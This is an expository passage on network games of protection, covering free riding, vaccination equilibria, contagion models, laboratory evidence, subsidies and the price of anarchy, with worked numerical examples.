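If *k* is not a whole number, there may be no equilibrium of this kind. In a complete network with *k* at 1.5, one full provider leaves everyone wanting another half-unit, but a second full provider would give too much. This happens because agents can provide fractions of a unit. If they had to choose between one unit and nothing, there would again be an equilibrium without random choices. Bramoullé and Kranton establish this in their 2015 chapter for a wide class of two-option games on networks with two-way links.

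If *k* is not a whole number and an equilibrium with only full providers and free riders exists, that equilibrium is stable. For example, in a star of four agents with *k* at 1.5, the three outer agents each provide the full unit and would provide more if they could, so they would not cut back if the centre contributed a small amount. The centre free rides because it receives three units, twice what it needs.

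### Where the comparison with contagion fails

In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, one providing neighbour can replace all of an agent's own effort. In a star network, the equilibrium in which only the centre provides depends on this assumption. If a neighbour's unit were worth only 0.9 of one's own, the outer agents would each provide 0.1 themselves, the centre would cut back, and that equilibrium would no longer hold. Only the equilibrium in which the outer agents provide would remain.

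When losses spread by contagion, a protected neighbour prevents only the losses that would spread through that neighbour. With the first section's numbers (a 10% direct risk of losing 1,000, and losses that always spread between unprotected neighbours), total protection is still worth 100 to an agent whose neighbours are all protected, and at least 190 if any neighbour is unprotected.

At a price of 150, agents abstain only if all their neighbours buy. The abstainers form a maximal independent set, whereas in Bramoullé and Kranton's model the buyers do. In a complete network of ten agents, nine buy and one free rides, compared with one buyer and nine free riders in their model. In a star, under both models, either the centre buys and the outer agents abstain, or the reverse.

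At a price of 200, the four-agent star has an equilibrium in which two outer agents buy protection while the third and the centre abstain. The third outer agent free rides even though its only neighbour, the centre, is unprotected. If nobody bought, losses from the other two outer agents could reach it through the centre, and protection would be worth 344 to it. Their purchases reduce that value to 190, which is below the price. An agent can therefore free ride on others two links away. This cannot happen in Bramoullé and Kranton's specialised equilibria because effort there benefits only direct neighbours.

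The maximal independent set is thus a good guide to who contributes when one neighbour's contribution is enough, as with shared information. For vaccines or antivirus software, the useful part of the model is its method of working out each agent's best response and then finding the sets of choices that are consistent with one another.

### A laboratory test

Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested the model on 300 people, mainly students at Utrecht University, in groups of four. The experiment used all six ways to connect four people so that nobody is cut off. Participants saw the whole network and received random positions in it. They could invest any amount from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, in producing "know-how" that their neighbours could also use. Each group played two or four of the networks for 20 rounds, and everyone saw all four investments and payoffs after each round. The main analysis leaves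 out the first five rounds as practice.

| Network | Links | No-buy share in specialised equilibria | Observed no-buy share | Average investment | Decisions in exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 25% or 75% | 16% | 0.50 | 4.7% |
| Line | 3 | 50% | 17% | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| Circle | 4 | 50% | 22% | 0.36 | 0.4% |
| Triangle plus one agent | 4 | 50% or 75% | 28% | 0.39 | 1.3% |
| All links but one | 5 | 50% or 75% | 29% | 0.34 | 2.3% |
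| Complete | 6 | 75% | 36% | 0.29 | 5.4% |

Overall, only 2.4% of decisions belonged to an exact equilibrium, or 5.4% if errors of up to 0.1 are allowed. This is far more than random choices would produce. Equilibrium is hard to reach because all four people must choose correctly at once, each from 101 options. Individuals chose well more often than whole groups did. About 17% of decisions exactly matched the best response to what the neighbours were doing in that round, and 31% came close.

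Participants also abstained less often than any specialised equilibrium predicts, and many invested part of a unit instead. On the circle, average investment was 0.36 units, close to the equilibrium in which everyone invests a third of a unit, but no group played that equilibrium even approximately.

The predictions about stability held up better. No group on the star reached the equilibrium in which the centre provides, even though groups earn more in it. Groups stayed in the same exact equilibrium for at least three consecutive rounds only five times. Four of these cases were on the star, with the outer agents providing, and one was on the network missing one link, with the two unlinked agents providing. In both equilibria, every free rider is linked to at least two providers. Five cases are weak evidence that groups settle where the theory predicts, but none contradicts it.

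Adding the last link did not lower payoffs as predicted. If groups had played the best equilibrium in each network, completing the network would have lowered the average payoff from 46.6 to 41.0. Groups earned 40.0 with one link missing and 41.0 with the network complete, which was not a statistically significant difference. The groups with one link missing had mostly failed to reach the better equilibrium, so there was little to lose. Average investment did fall, from 0.34 to 0.29, though different participants played the two networks.

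People with fewer neighbours invested more. After adjusting for the network and personal characteristics, Rosenkranz and Weitzel estimated that people with one neighbour invested about 0.25 more than people with two, and people with three about 0.10 less. The pattern remained when they excluded the star and the network with one missing link, where a single stable equilibrium might have produced it. Two measures of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict investment.

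On the star, outer agents invested an average of 0.56 units and the centre 0.34. The outer agents' investments were close to a best response, since the centre's contribution brought the total available to each of them to about 0.9 units. The centre received nearly 1.7 units from the others and would have earned more by investing nothing. It still earned 66 points a round, compared with 24 for each outer agent.

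## How the number of links changes the incentive to buy

The participants in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment could see the whole network. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated usually knows roughly how many people they meet, but not how many people those contacts meet or which of them will be vaccinated. Leduc and Momot model agents in this position, who know their own number of links and how common each number of links is in the population, but nothing else about the network. Agents with the same number of links therefore face the same decision.

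### From a random neighbour's risk to an equilibrium

In a large population, half the agents have one link and half have four. The direct risk is 5%, and a neighbour who suffers the loss passes it on with 50% probability. The loss is 100. Total protection is fully effective and costs 6.

An agent needs to know how many links to expect a neighbour to have. Four-link agents make up half the population but have four of every five link ends, so a random neighbour has four links with probability 80%. In general, the share of neighbours with *d* links is the share of agents with *d* links, multiplied by *d* and divided by the average number of links. Agents here have 2.5 links on average, while their neighbours have 3.4.

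The sociologist Scott Feld pointed out in 1991 that people's friends have more friends on average than they do, a pattern called the "friendship paradox". Jackson (2016), in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*, proves that in any network, neighbours have on average at least as many links as agents do, and more if any two linked agents differ in their number of links. This happens because popular people appear on many others' lists of friends, so they are counted many times in the average for friends. Fourteen schoolgirls in one data set had 2.6 friends on average, while their friends had 3.2. In an Indian village of 135 households, neighbours had over 40% more links than the average household.

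The agent can then work out *T*, the chance that a random neighbour suffers the loss. Suppose four-link agents buy and one-link agents do not. A four-link neighbour is safe, while a one-link neighbour, whose only link is to the agent, faces only the 5% direct risk. *T* is therefore 20% of 5%, or 1%. Leduc and Momot always leave out the link back to the agent when they calculate a neighbour's risk, because a loss caught from the agent is no new danger to the agent.

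When *T* is 1%, each neighbour has a 0.5% chance of passing on a loss. The total risk is about 5.5% for a one-link agent and about 6.9% for a four-link agent, so protection is worth 5.5 to the first and 6.9 to the second. At a price of 6, only four-link agents buy, as we supposed.

This match is the consistency condition. The agents' choices must be best responses to *T*, and *T* must be the risk that those choices produce. Leduc and Momot call the result a mean-field equilibrium, because each agent responds to the average state of the population instead of to particular neighbours. If nobody bought, for example, *T* would have to satisfy

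*T* = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × [0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − (1 − 0.5*T*)³)].

The power is three because a neighbour with four links has three besides the one to the agent. The solution is about 47%, and at that level everyone would want to buy.

| Who buys | Chance that a random neighbour suffers the loss | Value to a one-link agent | Value to a four-link agent | Equilibrium at a price of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
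| Nobody | 46.9% | 27.3 | 67.4 | No, all would buy |
| One-link agents only | 43.8% | 25.8 | 64.7 | No, all would buy |
| Four-link agents only | 1.0% | 5.5 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Everyone | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 | No, none would buy |

The one-link agents are free riders. Protection would be worth 27 to them if nobody else bought, but the four-link agents' purchases bring its value below the price. The one-link agents' purchases could not do the same for the four-link agents, because they would lower a random neighbour's risk only from 47% to 44%. One-link agents are few among the neighbours and pass on little risk.

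### Total protection: the well-connected buy

Leduc and Momot prove that every equilibrium under total protection has a threshold number of links. All agents above the threshold buy, none below it do, and agents exactly at it may buy with some probability. For any given *T*, each extra link adds contagion risk. Total protection removes all risk, so its value rises with the number of links. Contagion-only protection follows the same pattern.

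The equilibrium is also unique. Suppose there were two, with a higher *T* in one of them. Protection would be worth more to everyone in that equilibrium, so at least as many agents would buy. But more purchases make neighbours safer, so *T* could not be higher.

The price determines where the threshold falls, and also which of the abstainers are free riders.

| Price | One-link agents who buy | Four-link agents who buy | No-buy share | Free riders |
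|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | All | 0% | None |
| 6 | None | All | 50% | One-link agents |
| 20 | None | 44% | 78% | All abstainers |
| 40 | None | 21% | 90% | Abstaining four-link agents |
| 70 | None | None | 100% | None |

At a price of 20, agents with four links are indifferent between buying and abstaining because 44% of them buy. At a price of 40, agents with one link still benefit from their neighbours' purchases, but they are not free riding, since protection is never worth more than 27 to them.

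Having more links never makes an agent better off in this equilibrium. At a price of 6, four-link agents pay 6, while one-link agents pay nothing and lose 5.5 on average. However, agents with more links can still face less risk. Here the four-link agents face none, because they have bought protection, while the one-link agents face a risk of 5.5%.

The threshold does not depend on the details of Leduc and Momot's contagion process. La (2015), in *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection*, also finds a threshold in a model of cyberattacks where an agent can suffer several losses, each adding to its cost. Hota and Sundaram (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making*, find a unique equilibrium with the same kind of threshold for a disease that people can catch again after recovering.

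Hota and Sundaram also consider agents who overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, as people tend to do in behavioural experiments. There is still a threshold, but it moves. If vaccination costs a large fraction of the loss, agents near the threshold face a high chance of infection, which they underrate, so fewer vaccinate. If it costs a small fraction, those agents face a low chance, which they overrate, so more vaccinate.

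Leduc and Momot let the price depend on demand, as when a vaccine is scarce. The threshold still holds whether demand raises or lowers the price. They can guarantee a single equilibrium only if demand raises it, because a price that falls as more people buy gives agents a reason to buy when others do.

### Direct-risk protection: the order reverses

Protection that stops only the direct risk is worth less to an agent with more links, because one of its neighbours is more likely to pass on a loss anyway. Leduc and Momot show that only agents with fewer links than some threshold buy it.

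Suppose the same population faces a direct risk of 20%, neighbours pass on a loss with probability 30%, and complete protection against the direct risk costs 15.

| Who buys | Chance that a random neighbour suffers the loss | Value to a one-link agent | Value to a four-link agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.7% | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| One-link agents only | 33.4% | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| Everyone | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

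There are two equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. In the first, only the one-link agents buy, and in the second, everyone does. The one-link agents bear an average cost of 25 in the first equilibrium (15 for protection and 10 in expected losses), and the four-link agents bear 47.5. Everyone pays 15 in the second. The four-link agents who abstain are not free riding, because protection would be worth even less to them if the one-link agents stopped buying.

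Leduc and Momot apply this to airports that screen only the bags checked in there. A hub with many connecting flights has the least to gain from screening, although it is the airport most likely to pass on a threat. Under total protection, by contrast, the agents who could spread a loss most widely are the ones who buy.

### When the threat becomes more infectious

In the first example, 44% of agents with four links buy total protection at a price of 20. The share rises to 76% if infected neighbours always pass on the loss instead of doing so half the time. The extra purchases halve a random neighbour's chance of suffering the loss, from 8.4% to 4.2%. This exactly offsets the doubled infectiousness, so the chance that a given neighbour passes on a loss stays at 4.2%.

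At a price of 6, greater infectiousness prompts no extra purchases. The four-link agents were all buying already and the one-link agents still do not find it worthwhile, so the chance that a given neighbour passes on a loss doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Leduc and Momot prove that greater infectiousness never lowers this chance. Only extra purchases could lower it, but a lower chance would give agents less reason to buy than before.

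Direct-risk protection does not limit the rise in risk in this way. In the equilibrium where only one-link agents buy it, raising the transmission probability from 30% to 50% would increase a random neighbour's risk from 33% to 56% even if purchases stayed the same. Protection would then be worth only 14.4 to one-link agents, less than its price of 15, so they would stop buying and the neighbour's risk would rise to 64%.

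Everyone buying remains an equilibrium. When everyone is protected and transmission is 50%, however, the consistency condition has two solutions, *T* = 0 and *T* = 35%, although Leduc and Momot assume that it has only one for any set of purchases. Only the first makes sense, because the second describes losses passing endlessly between neighbours when nobody suffered a direct loss to start them.

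### When protection improves

Better total protection removes more of the buyer's risk, which makes it more valuable. But it also makes neighbours who have bought it safer, which leaves the buyer less risk to remove.

The incentive to buy also changes with the effectiveness of protection, which is the fraction of an agent's total risk that protection removes. In the next example, every agent has four links, the direct risk is 5%, losses always spread to unprotected neighbours, and protection costs 20 against a loss of 100.

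| Effectiveness | Agents who buy | Chance that a random neighbour suffers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100% |
| 50% | All | 39% |
| 70% | All | 7.3% |
| 80% | 90% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 74% | 4.2% |

When protection is 10% effective, it cannot be worth more than 10, so nobody pays 20 for it. At 70%, everyone buys. Above 70%, neighbours become so safe that some agents stop buying, and when protection is complete, a quarter of the population free rides. The risk still falls, because those who continue to buy are better protected.

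The first two rows contradict Leduc and Momot's claim that improving protection never increases purchases. Their proof correctly shows that a random neighbour's risk cannot rise. They then infer that agents have less reason to buy, which would follow only if effectiveness did not also enter the purchase rule directly. The safe conclusion is that better total protection lowers the risk from neighbours, whether or not more people buy it.

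### Why denser networks have no simple effect

If neighbours tend to have more links, fewer agents buy direct-risk protection in both the lowest and the highest equilibrium. Leduc and Momot give no equivalent result for total protection, because the new links may lead to either buyers or non-buyers.

Both can happen in the first example at a price of 5.4. All the four-link agents buy, and now some one-link agents do too. The table shows what happens if each one-link agent gains a second link, or if each four-link agent gains two more.

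| Population | Average number of links | Neighbours from the less connected half | No-buy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half one link, half four | 2.5 | 20% | 42% |
| Half two links, half four | 3.0 | 33% | 12% |
| Half one link, half six | 3.5 | 14% | 50% |

Only the less connected agents may be unprotected. If they gain links, they become more exposed and more common among everyone's neighbours, so more of them buy. When the agents who always buy gain links instead, a random neighbour becomes safer, and all the one-link agents free ride.

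La's numerical results show that a network can become less safe even as more agents buy protection. In networks where agents had up to 20 links, more agents generally protected themselves as the average number of links rose. But the number of links at which agents began to buy usually rose too, as did the chance that a single infection would spread to a sizeable part of the network. La suspects that purchases by the best-connected agents let some moderately connected ones free ride, and that these unprotected agents spread the infection further because they have more links than the unprotected agents in a sparser network.

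*Dynamic Vaccination Game in a Heterogeneous Mixing Population* (2019) reports a different pattern. As the average number of links rose, people with fewer than five links vaccinated more and people with 15 or more vaccinated less. According to the paper, the second group vaccinated less because infection reaches them so fast in a dense network that only a very high rate of vaccination would lower their risk even slightly. Total protection therefore has less value when it arrives too late. Leduc and Momot exclude this possibility by having everyone choose before any losses occur.

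### When links bring help but no exposure

Even when purchases are strategic substitutes, well-connected agents do not necessarily buy. In *Network Games*, Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) study agents who also know only their own number of links, but play a best-shot game, in which one provider in a neighbourhood is enough. An agent therefore gains from providing only if its neighbours are unlikely to provide.

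Suppose the benefit is 100 and the cost is 50 in the population where half the agents have one link and half have four. In equilibrium, the one-link agents provide and the four-link agents free ride, so a random neighbour provides with probability 20%. A one-link agent has an 80% chance of having no neighbour who provides, which makes providing worth 80. For a four-link agent, the chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so providing is worth only 41. Half the population abstains, as it did for total protection at a price of 6, but in that case the abstainers were the one-link agents.

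In the best-shot game, an extra link can only reduce a person's need to provide, because the new neighbour either provides, which helps, or doesn't, which changes nothing. With complete total protection, an extra link can only increase the need to buy, because a neighbour who doesn't buy is a danger and one who does makes no difference.

Agents with more links do better than others in the best-shot game, whereas extra links are at best harmless under total protection. Galeotti and colleagues mention immunisation as an application, but their best-shot game suits it poorly, because a friend's vaccine does not immunise anyone else and each extra contact is a possible source of infection.

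When agents know only their own number of links, the star also loses one of its two equilibria from the previous section, leaving the one in which the centre free rides.

In the best-shot game, a denser network makes a random neighbour less likely to provide protection, even though agents with a given number of links become more willing to provide it. The effect on total protection has no definite direction. In an example from Galeotti and colleagues, providing protection costs 39% of the benefit, and a random neighbour is equally likely to have one link or two. Agents with one link provide and those with two do not, so a random neighbour provides half the time. If neighbours are instead equally likely to have two or three links, agents with two links provide 75% of the time and those with three never do, so a random neighbour provides only 37.5% of the time.

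The friendship paradox also distorts what agents see in the two games. Jackson notes that people overestimate their peers' free riding when actions are strategic substitutes. This happens in the best-shot game because the well-connected free ride and are over-represented among neighbours. In the example, half the agents abstain, but 80% of neighbours do. The error is reversed under total protection, where half the agents abstain at a price of 6 but only 20% of neighbours do. Someone who judged by their own contacts would then overestimate how common protection is.

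### Do neighbours suffer losses independently?

Leduc and Momot's formula treats neighbours' losses as independent, but often they are not, because neighbours may be linked to each other or share another contact. *The SIS process on Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2024) describes how, with a disease that people can catch repeatedly, neighbours tend to be healthy or infected together. A calculation that ignores this overestimates how many people are infected.

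The three-agent example from the first section shows how large the error can be. All three agents are linked, each has a 10% direct risk of losing 1,000, and losses always spread. If nobody is protected, an agent's two neighbours can infect each other, so each has a 19% chance of suffering a loss that did not start with the agent. Either both neighbours suffer such a loss or neither does, so the chance that at least one does is also 19%. If the two chances were independent, it would be 34%. Total protection is worth 271, but someone who assumed independence would value it at 410 and wrongly buy it at a price of 300. The same mistake would make direct-risk protection seem worth 66 instead of 81.

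The error does not run in this direction for every disease. *Some aspects of the Markovian SIRS epidemic on networks* (2019) explains that assuming independence gives an upper limit on infection risk when neighbours' infections are positively correlated. Researchers had claimed to prove that this correlation is always positive in two standard models. Rodriguez, Roldán-Correa and Valencia (2018) showed that the proof fails for diseases that leave people immune, and gave a small network in which two people's infections at the same moment are negatively correlated.

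That counterexample does not apply to Leduc and Momot's model, where the outcome is whether an agent ever suffers the loss, not whether two agents are infected at the same time. With purchases fixed, another direct loss or transmission can only add victims, so neighbours' losses cannot be negatively correlated. For a given risk to each neighbour, the independence formula therefore never understates contagion risk. It can overstate the value of total protection and understate the value of direct-risk protection.

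Errors can also arise when the calculation lets an agent's own infection return to it. *Spurious self-feedback of mean-field predictions inflates infection curves* (2023) examines this effect in simpler equations. Leduc and Momot largely avoid it by leaving out the link back to the agent, although in a real network the infection could still return through a third party.

Tests on real networks suggest that such approximations can work better than their assumptions imply. *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks* (2010) compared predictions with simulations on 21 networks. Accuracy depended on how many links agents and their neighbours had, and predictions for a map of the internet were good even though it averaged only four links per agent. Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering*,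 found that calculations ignoring closed loops of links can be very accurate even where many neighbours are linked to each other, provided that the typical distance between agents is about as short as in a comparable random network. However, these tests took behaviour as given. A small error in the estimated risk could still change who buys when the price is close to the value of protection, as in the example with a price of 6.

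Leduc and Momot accept that independence may be unrealistic in small or dense networks, but argue that their thresholds should hold approximately as long as contagion risk rises with the number of links. That risk does not necessarily rise with links if agents know the network. For example, when losses always spread, all agents in a connected unprotected group have the same chance of loss, so an agent at the end of a chain values total protection as much as one in the middle.

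The model also assumes that an agent's number of links is independent of its neighbours' numbers. Galeotti and colleagues point out that scientists with many co-authors tend to work with others who have many, while well-connected internet routers tend to link to poorly connected ones. In the extreme version of the scientists' pattern, where agents are linked only to others with the same number of links, about 58% of one-link agents and 91% of four-link agents would buy total protection at a price of 6. One-link agents would have no four-link neighbours to free ride on, while some four-link agents could free ride on one another. Well-connected agents would still buy more often, but there would no longer be a sharp threshold.

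## How far free riding leaves protection below the best level for all

The social optimum is the level of protection that minimises the total of everyone's expected losses and spending on protection. Because protection costs money, the optimum may leave some people without it. The three linked agents from the first section show how far an equilibrium can fall short of this optimum. Each has a 10% direct risk of losing 1,000, losses always spread between unprotected agents, and protection costs 200.

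| Buyers | Spending | Expected losses | Total cost | Value of one more purchase to its buyer | Value to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 813 | 813 | 271 | 162 |
| 1 | 200 | 380 | 580 | 190 | 90 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 600 | – | – |

The group does best with two buyers, but in equilibrium only one agent buys. A second purchase would be worth 280 to the group, more than its price, but the buyer would receive only 190 of that. The equilibrium in which all three agents choose at random is worse still. Each is indifferent between buying and abstaining, so each bears an average cost of 200, for a total of 600.

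The standard way to close the gap, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is to pay each buyer a subsidy equal to the value of the spillover. At the optimum this is 90, because the third agent's expected loss would rise from 100 to 190 if either buyer dropped out. Protection then costs each buyer 110, so a second agent buys and the third still abstains. Any subsidy between 10 and 100 has the same effect, but a larger one leads all three to buy, which costs the group more than it saves. The subsidy itself only moves money between people, so it does not count towards the group's total cost. A fine of 90 for abstaining would create the same incentive, and a later section describes an experiment with fines.

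The third agent is still a free rider at the optimum. A policy that ended free riding altogether would therefore overshoot.

### Why voluntary vaccination stops short of eradication

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the Theory of Games*, argued that voluntary vaccination cannot eradicate a disease if people see any risk in the vaccine. Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, restate the model behind this argument, which has four steps:

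1. The vaccine protects completely, but people believe that it carries some risk of harm. The relative cost *r* is the perceived harm from vaccination divided by the perceived harm from infection.
2. Everyone has the same beliefs and the same chance of meeting an infected person, and chooses whichever option has the lower expected harm.
3. If a share *p* of the population is vaccinated, an unvaccinated person's chance of infection is 1 − 1/[*R*₀(1 − *p*)], where *R*₀ is the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. This chance falls to zero at a critical coverage of 1 − 1/*R*₀.
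4. At the critical coverage, vaccination no longer benefits the person who gets it but still has a perceived cost, so people abstain. Coverage settles where the chance of infection equals *r*, at 1 − 1/[*R*₀(1 − *r*)]. For any *r* above zero, this is less than the critical coverage.

| *R*₀ | Critical coverage | Coverage if *r* is 10% | Coverage if *r* is 50% | Coverage if *r* is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
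| 5 | 80% | 78% | 60% | 0% |
| 15 | 93% | 93% (slightly below critical) | 87% | 0% |

*Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* argues that the success of such programmes may undermine them, because the risk of infection falls while the perceived risk of the vaccine stays the same. Like the H1N1 paper's argument in the first section, this one holds only if all infection comes through other people.

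The shortfall in the first row is only two percentage points, but the personal benefit of vaccination there is far smaller than the public benefit. In this model, the share of people who become infected is 1 − *p* − 1/*R*₀, so each additional vaccination prevents one infection. When *r* is 10%, there is only a 10% chance that the prevented infection would have been the vaccinated person's own, and the other 90% of the benefit goes to other people. Because each vaccination prevents one infection, the best level for all is the critical coverage whenever vaccination is less harmful than infection. Reaching that level takes a subsidy that offsets all the perceived harm of vaccination, because people have almost no risk of infection when coverage is close to it.

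With an *R*₀ of 5, voluntary choice makes the total harm 25% higher than at the optimum. This calculation assumes that people's beliefs about the vaccine are correct. If people exaggerate its risk, the true excess is larger. In *Group Interest Versus Self-Interest in Smallpox Vaccination Policy*, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) applied similar reasoning to preparations for a smallpox attack. They found that voluntary vaccination was unlikely to reach the best level for the group, and that the shortfall would substantially increase expected deaths after an attack.

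Bauch and Earn also concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more for diseases that spread more easily, such as measles. The equilibrium formula supports this for severe scares. If *r* rises from 10% to 100%, coverage falls from 93% to zero when *R*₀ is 15, but only from 78% to zero when *R*₀ is 5. If *r* rises only to 50%, coverage falls less for the more infectious disease, by 6 points compared with 18 for the less infectious one.

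They also concluded that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer. One possible reason follows from the formula for infection risk. Suppose that *R*₀ is 5, a scare has reduced coverage to zero, and *r* then returns to 10%. An unvaccinated person at first faces an 80% risk of infection and has a strong reason to get vaccinated. By the time coverage has recovered to 77%, that risk is only 13%, slightly above *r*, so the last few points of coverage may return slowly.

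Voluntary vaccination did produce herd immunity in a laboratory experiment reported in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* (Lim and Zhang, 2020). Lim and Zhang attribute this to the credible threat of an epidemic if too few players vaccinated. The result is compatible with Bauch and Earn's mathematics, which assumes a population so large that no individual affects the outcome. In a small group, one person's abstention can take coverage below the critical level, so that person may have good reason to vaccinate.

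### Uneven contact networks

Some people have more contacts than others. Tjikundi and Broom model the vaccination game on networks to see how this changes coverage. They assume that people know the average risk of infection but not their own, so everyone vaccinates with the same probability.

Their formulas can be used to compare two networks in which people have eight contacts on average. In the even network, everyone has eight. In the uneven one, 20 people have five contacts each and five people have 20 each, and every contact links someone in one group to someone in the other. An infected person passes the disease to a third of their unprotected contacts on average.

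| Share vaccinated | Average risk to the unvaccinated, even network | Average risk to the unvaccinated, uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 33.1% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 16.2% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

When the drawbacks of vaccination seem small, the uneven network has higher coverage, because the disease keeps circulating through the well-connected people and gives everyone else a reason to vaccinate. When the drawbacks seem large, the uneven network has lower coverage. Most of its members have few contacts, so the average risk is slightly lower when hardly anyone is vaccinated, and smaller perceived drawbacks are enough to stop people vaccinating.

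Tjikundi and Broom found the same reversal in data on real contacts. In a Malawian village of 86 people, coverage was higher than in an evenly mixed population when *r* was below about 39%, and lower when *r* was above that. Vaccination stopped when *r* reached 59%, compared with 64% under even mixing. In a primary school, where the number of contacts varied less from pupil to pupil, the network made almost no difference. The gap was widest in three networks of Facebook users and pages. A "like" between two pages does not transmit disease, so these are better read as examples of very uneven networks rather than as forecasts.

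Contact networks do not make eradication possible in equilibrium, because the average risk of infection must still equal *r*, which requires the disease to persist. But if the five well-connected people in the uneven network vaccinated, the disease could not spread between the others, and 20% coverage would achieve what takes 70% when everyone vaccinates with the same probability. In Leduc and Momot's model, where people know their own number of contacts, the well-connected are the ones who buy total protection.

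### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the three-agent example it is 600/500, or 1.2. It can be far higher in a large network, as James Aspnes, Kevin Chang and Aleksandr Yampolskiy showed with their inoculation game.

In this game, a virus starts at a random agent and infects every agent it can reach without passing through a protected one. In a network of *n* agents, an unprotected agent in a connected group of *k* unprotected agents is therefore infected with probability *k*/*n*.

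In a star of ten agents, with a loss of 1,000 and a price of 950, the best outcome is for only the centre to buy protection. The nine outer agents are then cut off from one another and each faces an expected loss of 100, so the total cost is 1,850. This is an equilibrium because the centre would face a certain loss of 1,000 if it did not buy.

In another equilibrium, one outer agent buys and the centre does not. The other nine agents remain connected and each faces an expected loss of 900, so none of them will pay 950 for protection. The total cost is 9,050, almost five times the minimum. The no-buy share is 90% in both equilibria, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

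In the worse equilibrium, the centre's purchase would save the centre 900 and the eight unprotected outer agents 6,400. A subsidy of just over 50, offered only to the centre, would be enough to make it buy. The outer agent who had bought protection would then stop, because its expected loss without protection would be only 100. The centre would keep buying even if the subsidy ended, because it would now face a certain loss if it stopped.

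With 100 agents and a price of 995, the same comparison gives a ratio of about 50. The price of anarchy can thus grow in proportion to the number of agents. It cannot grow faster, because no agent bears more than the price of protection in equilibrium (buying is always an option), and the best arrangement in a connected network costs at least the price of one purchase if protection is worth buying at all. Finding that arrangement is computationally hard in large networks, but Aspnes and colleagues gave a method for approximating it.

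In *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion*, Zhang and Kapoor (2025) study a large population whose members choose among precautions such as wearing masks or staying at home. Safer precautions bring in less income. They measure the price of anarchy in benefits instead of costs, dividing the highest possible total payoff by the total in the worst equilibrium. They prove that this ratio is at most 1.145 × *e*^*R*₀/*R*₀ when everyone belongs to a single population. The World Health Organization's early estimates of *R*₀ for COVID-19 ran from 1.4 to 2.4, which gives upper limits of 3.3 and 5.3.

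These are upper limits, and the actual damage can be smaller. At an *R*₀ of 1, the formula gives 3.1, but the true ratio is 1 because the contagion dies out immediately and selfish choices do no harm. Zhang and Kapoor's simulations also show that the limits are too high. Their limit for several interacting populations, such as countries, grows exponentially with both *R*₀ and the amount of interaction.

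### When agents buy too much

According to Leduc and Momot, Daron Acemoglu, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar (2016) found that people can buy too much protection as well as too little, although we would expect free riding to make them buy too little. Both outcomes are possible whether attacks are random or targeted, but for different reasons.

With random attacks, one agent's free riding can push others into buying too much. If protection in the ten-agent star costs 450, the best outcome is still for the centre alone to buy, at a total cost of 1,350. In another equilibrium, six outer agents buy and the centre does not. The centre and the other three outer agents abstain because each faces an expected loss of 400, which is less than the price of protection. Each of the six keeps buying because dropping out would leave it with an expected loss of 500. The group buys six times as much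 protection as it should, and its total cost is 4,300. A general subsidy would be a poor remedy because the problem is which agents buy.

With targeted attacks, protection can harm others by diverting the attacker towards them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses where to strike after seeing how much each agent has invested. In a simpler example, an attacker always strikes one of two unlinked firms. If only one firm is protected, the attacker strikes the other; otherwise it chooses at random. An attack always succeeds against an unprotected firm and succeeds half the time against a protected one. A successful attack costs the victim 1,000, and protection costs 400.

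| Firms that buy | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 each | 1,000 |
| One | 0 for the buyer, 1,000 for the other | 1,400 |
| Both | 250 each | 1,300 |

Buying saves a firm 500 if the other abstains and 750 if the other buys, so both firms buy. Each then bears a cost of 650, compared with 500 if neither had bought. Because a purchase here makes the other firm less safe, a tax on protection would bring the firms closer to the optimum than a subsidy would.

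Diversion leads to overinvestment when protection mostly moves an attack elsewhere and does little to stop it. If protection stopped every attack, both firms would still buy, but their total cost would be 800, less than the 1,000 they would lose without it. Overinvestment through diversion can happen with burglars or hackers who look for easy targets, but not with viruses or fires, which don't target the less protected.

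### When agents choose their links as well

In the inoculation game the network is fixed, but firms and computer owners can often choose their connections. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, analyse a model in which agents buy both links and immunisation. An attacker then strikes one agent and destroys the whole connected group of unprotected agents around it. Each survivor's payoff is the number of surviving agents it can reach, itself included, minus what it spent.

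If every agent could reach every other, their benefits would total *n*², where *n* is the number of agents. Doubez and colleagues prove that welfare falls short of this by at most an amount proportional to *n*, the same order as when there is no attacker. The result covers attackers who strike at random, who try to infect as many agents as possible, or who try to minimise welfare. For the first two, earlier work had shown only that the shortfall grows no faster than *n*^(5/3), so ten times as many agents could mean a shortfall about 46 times as large.

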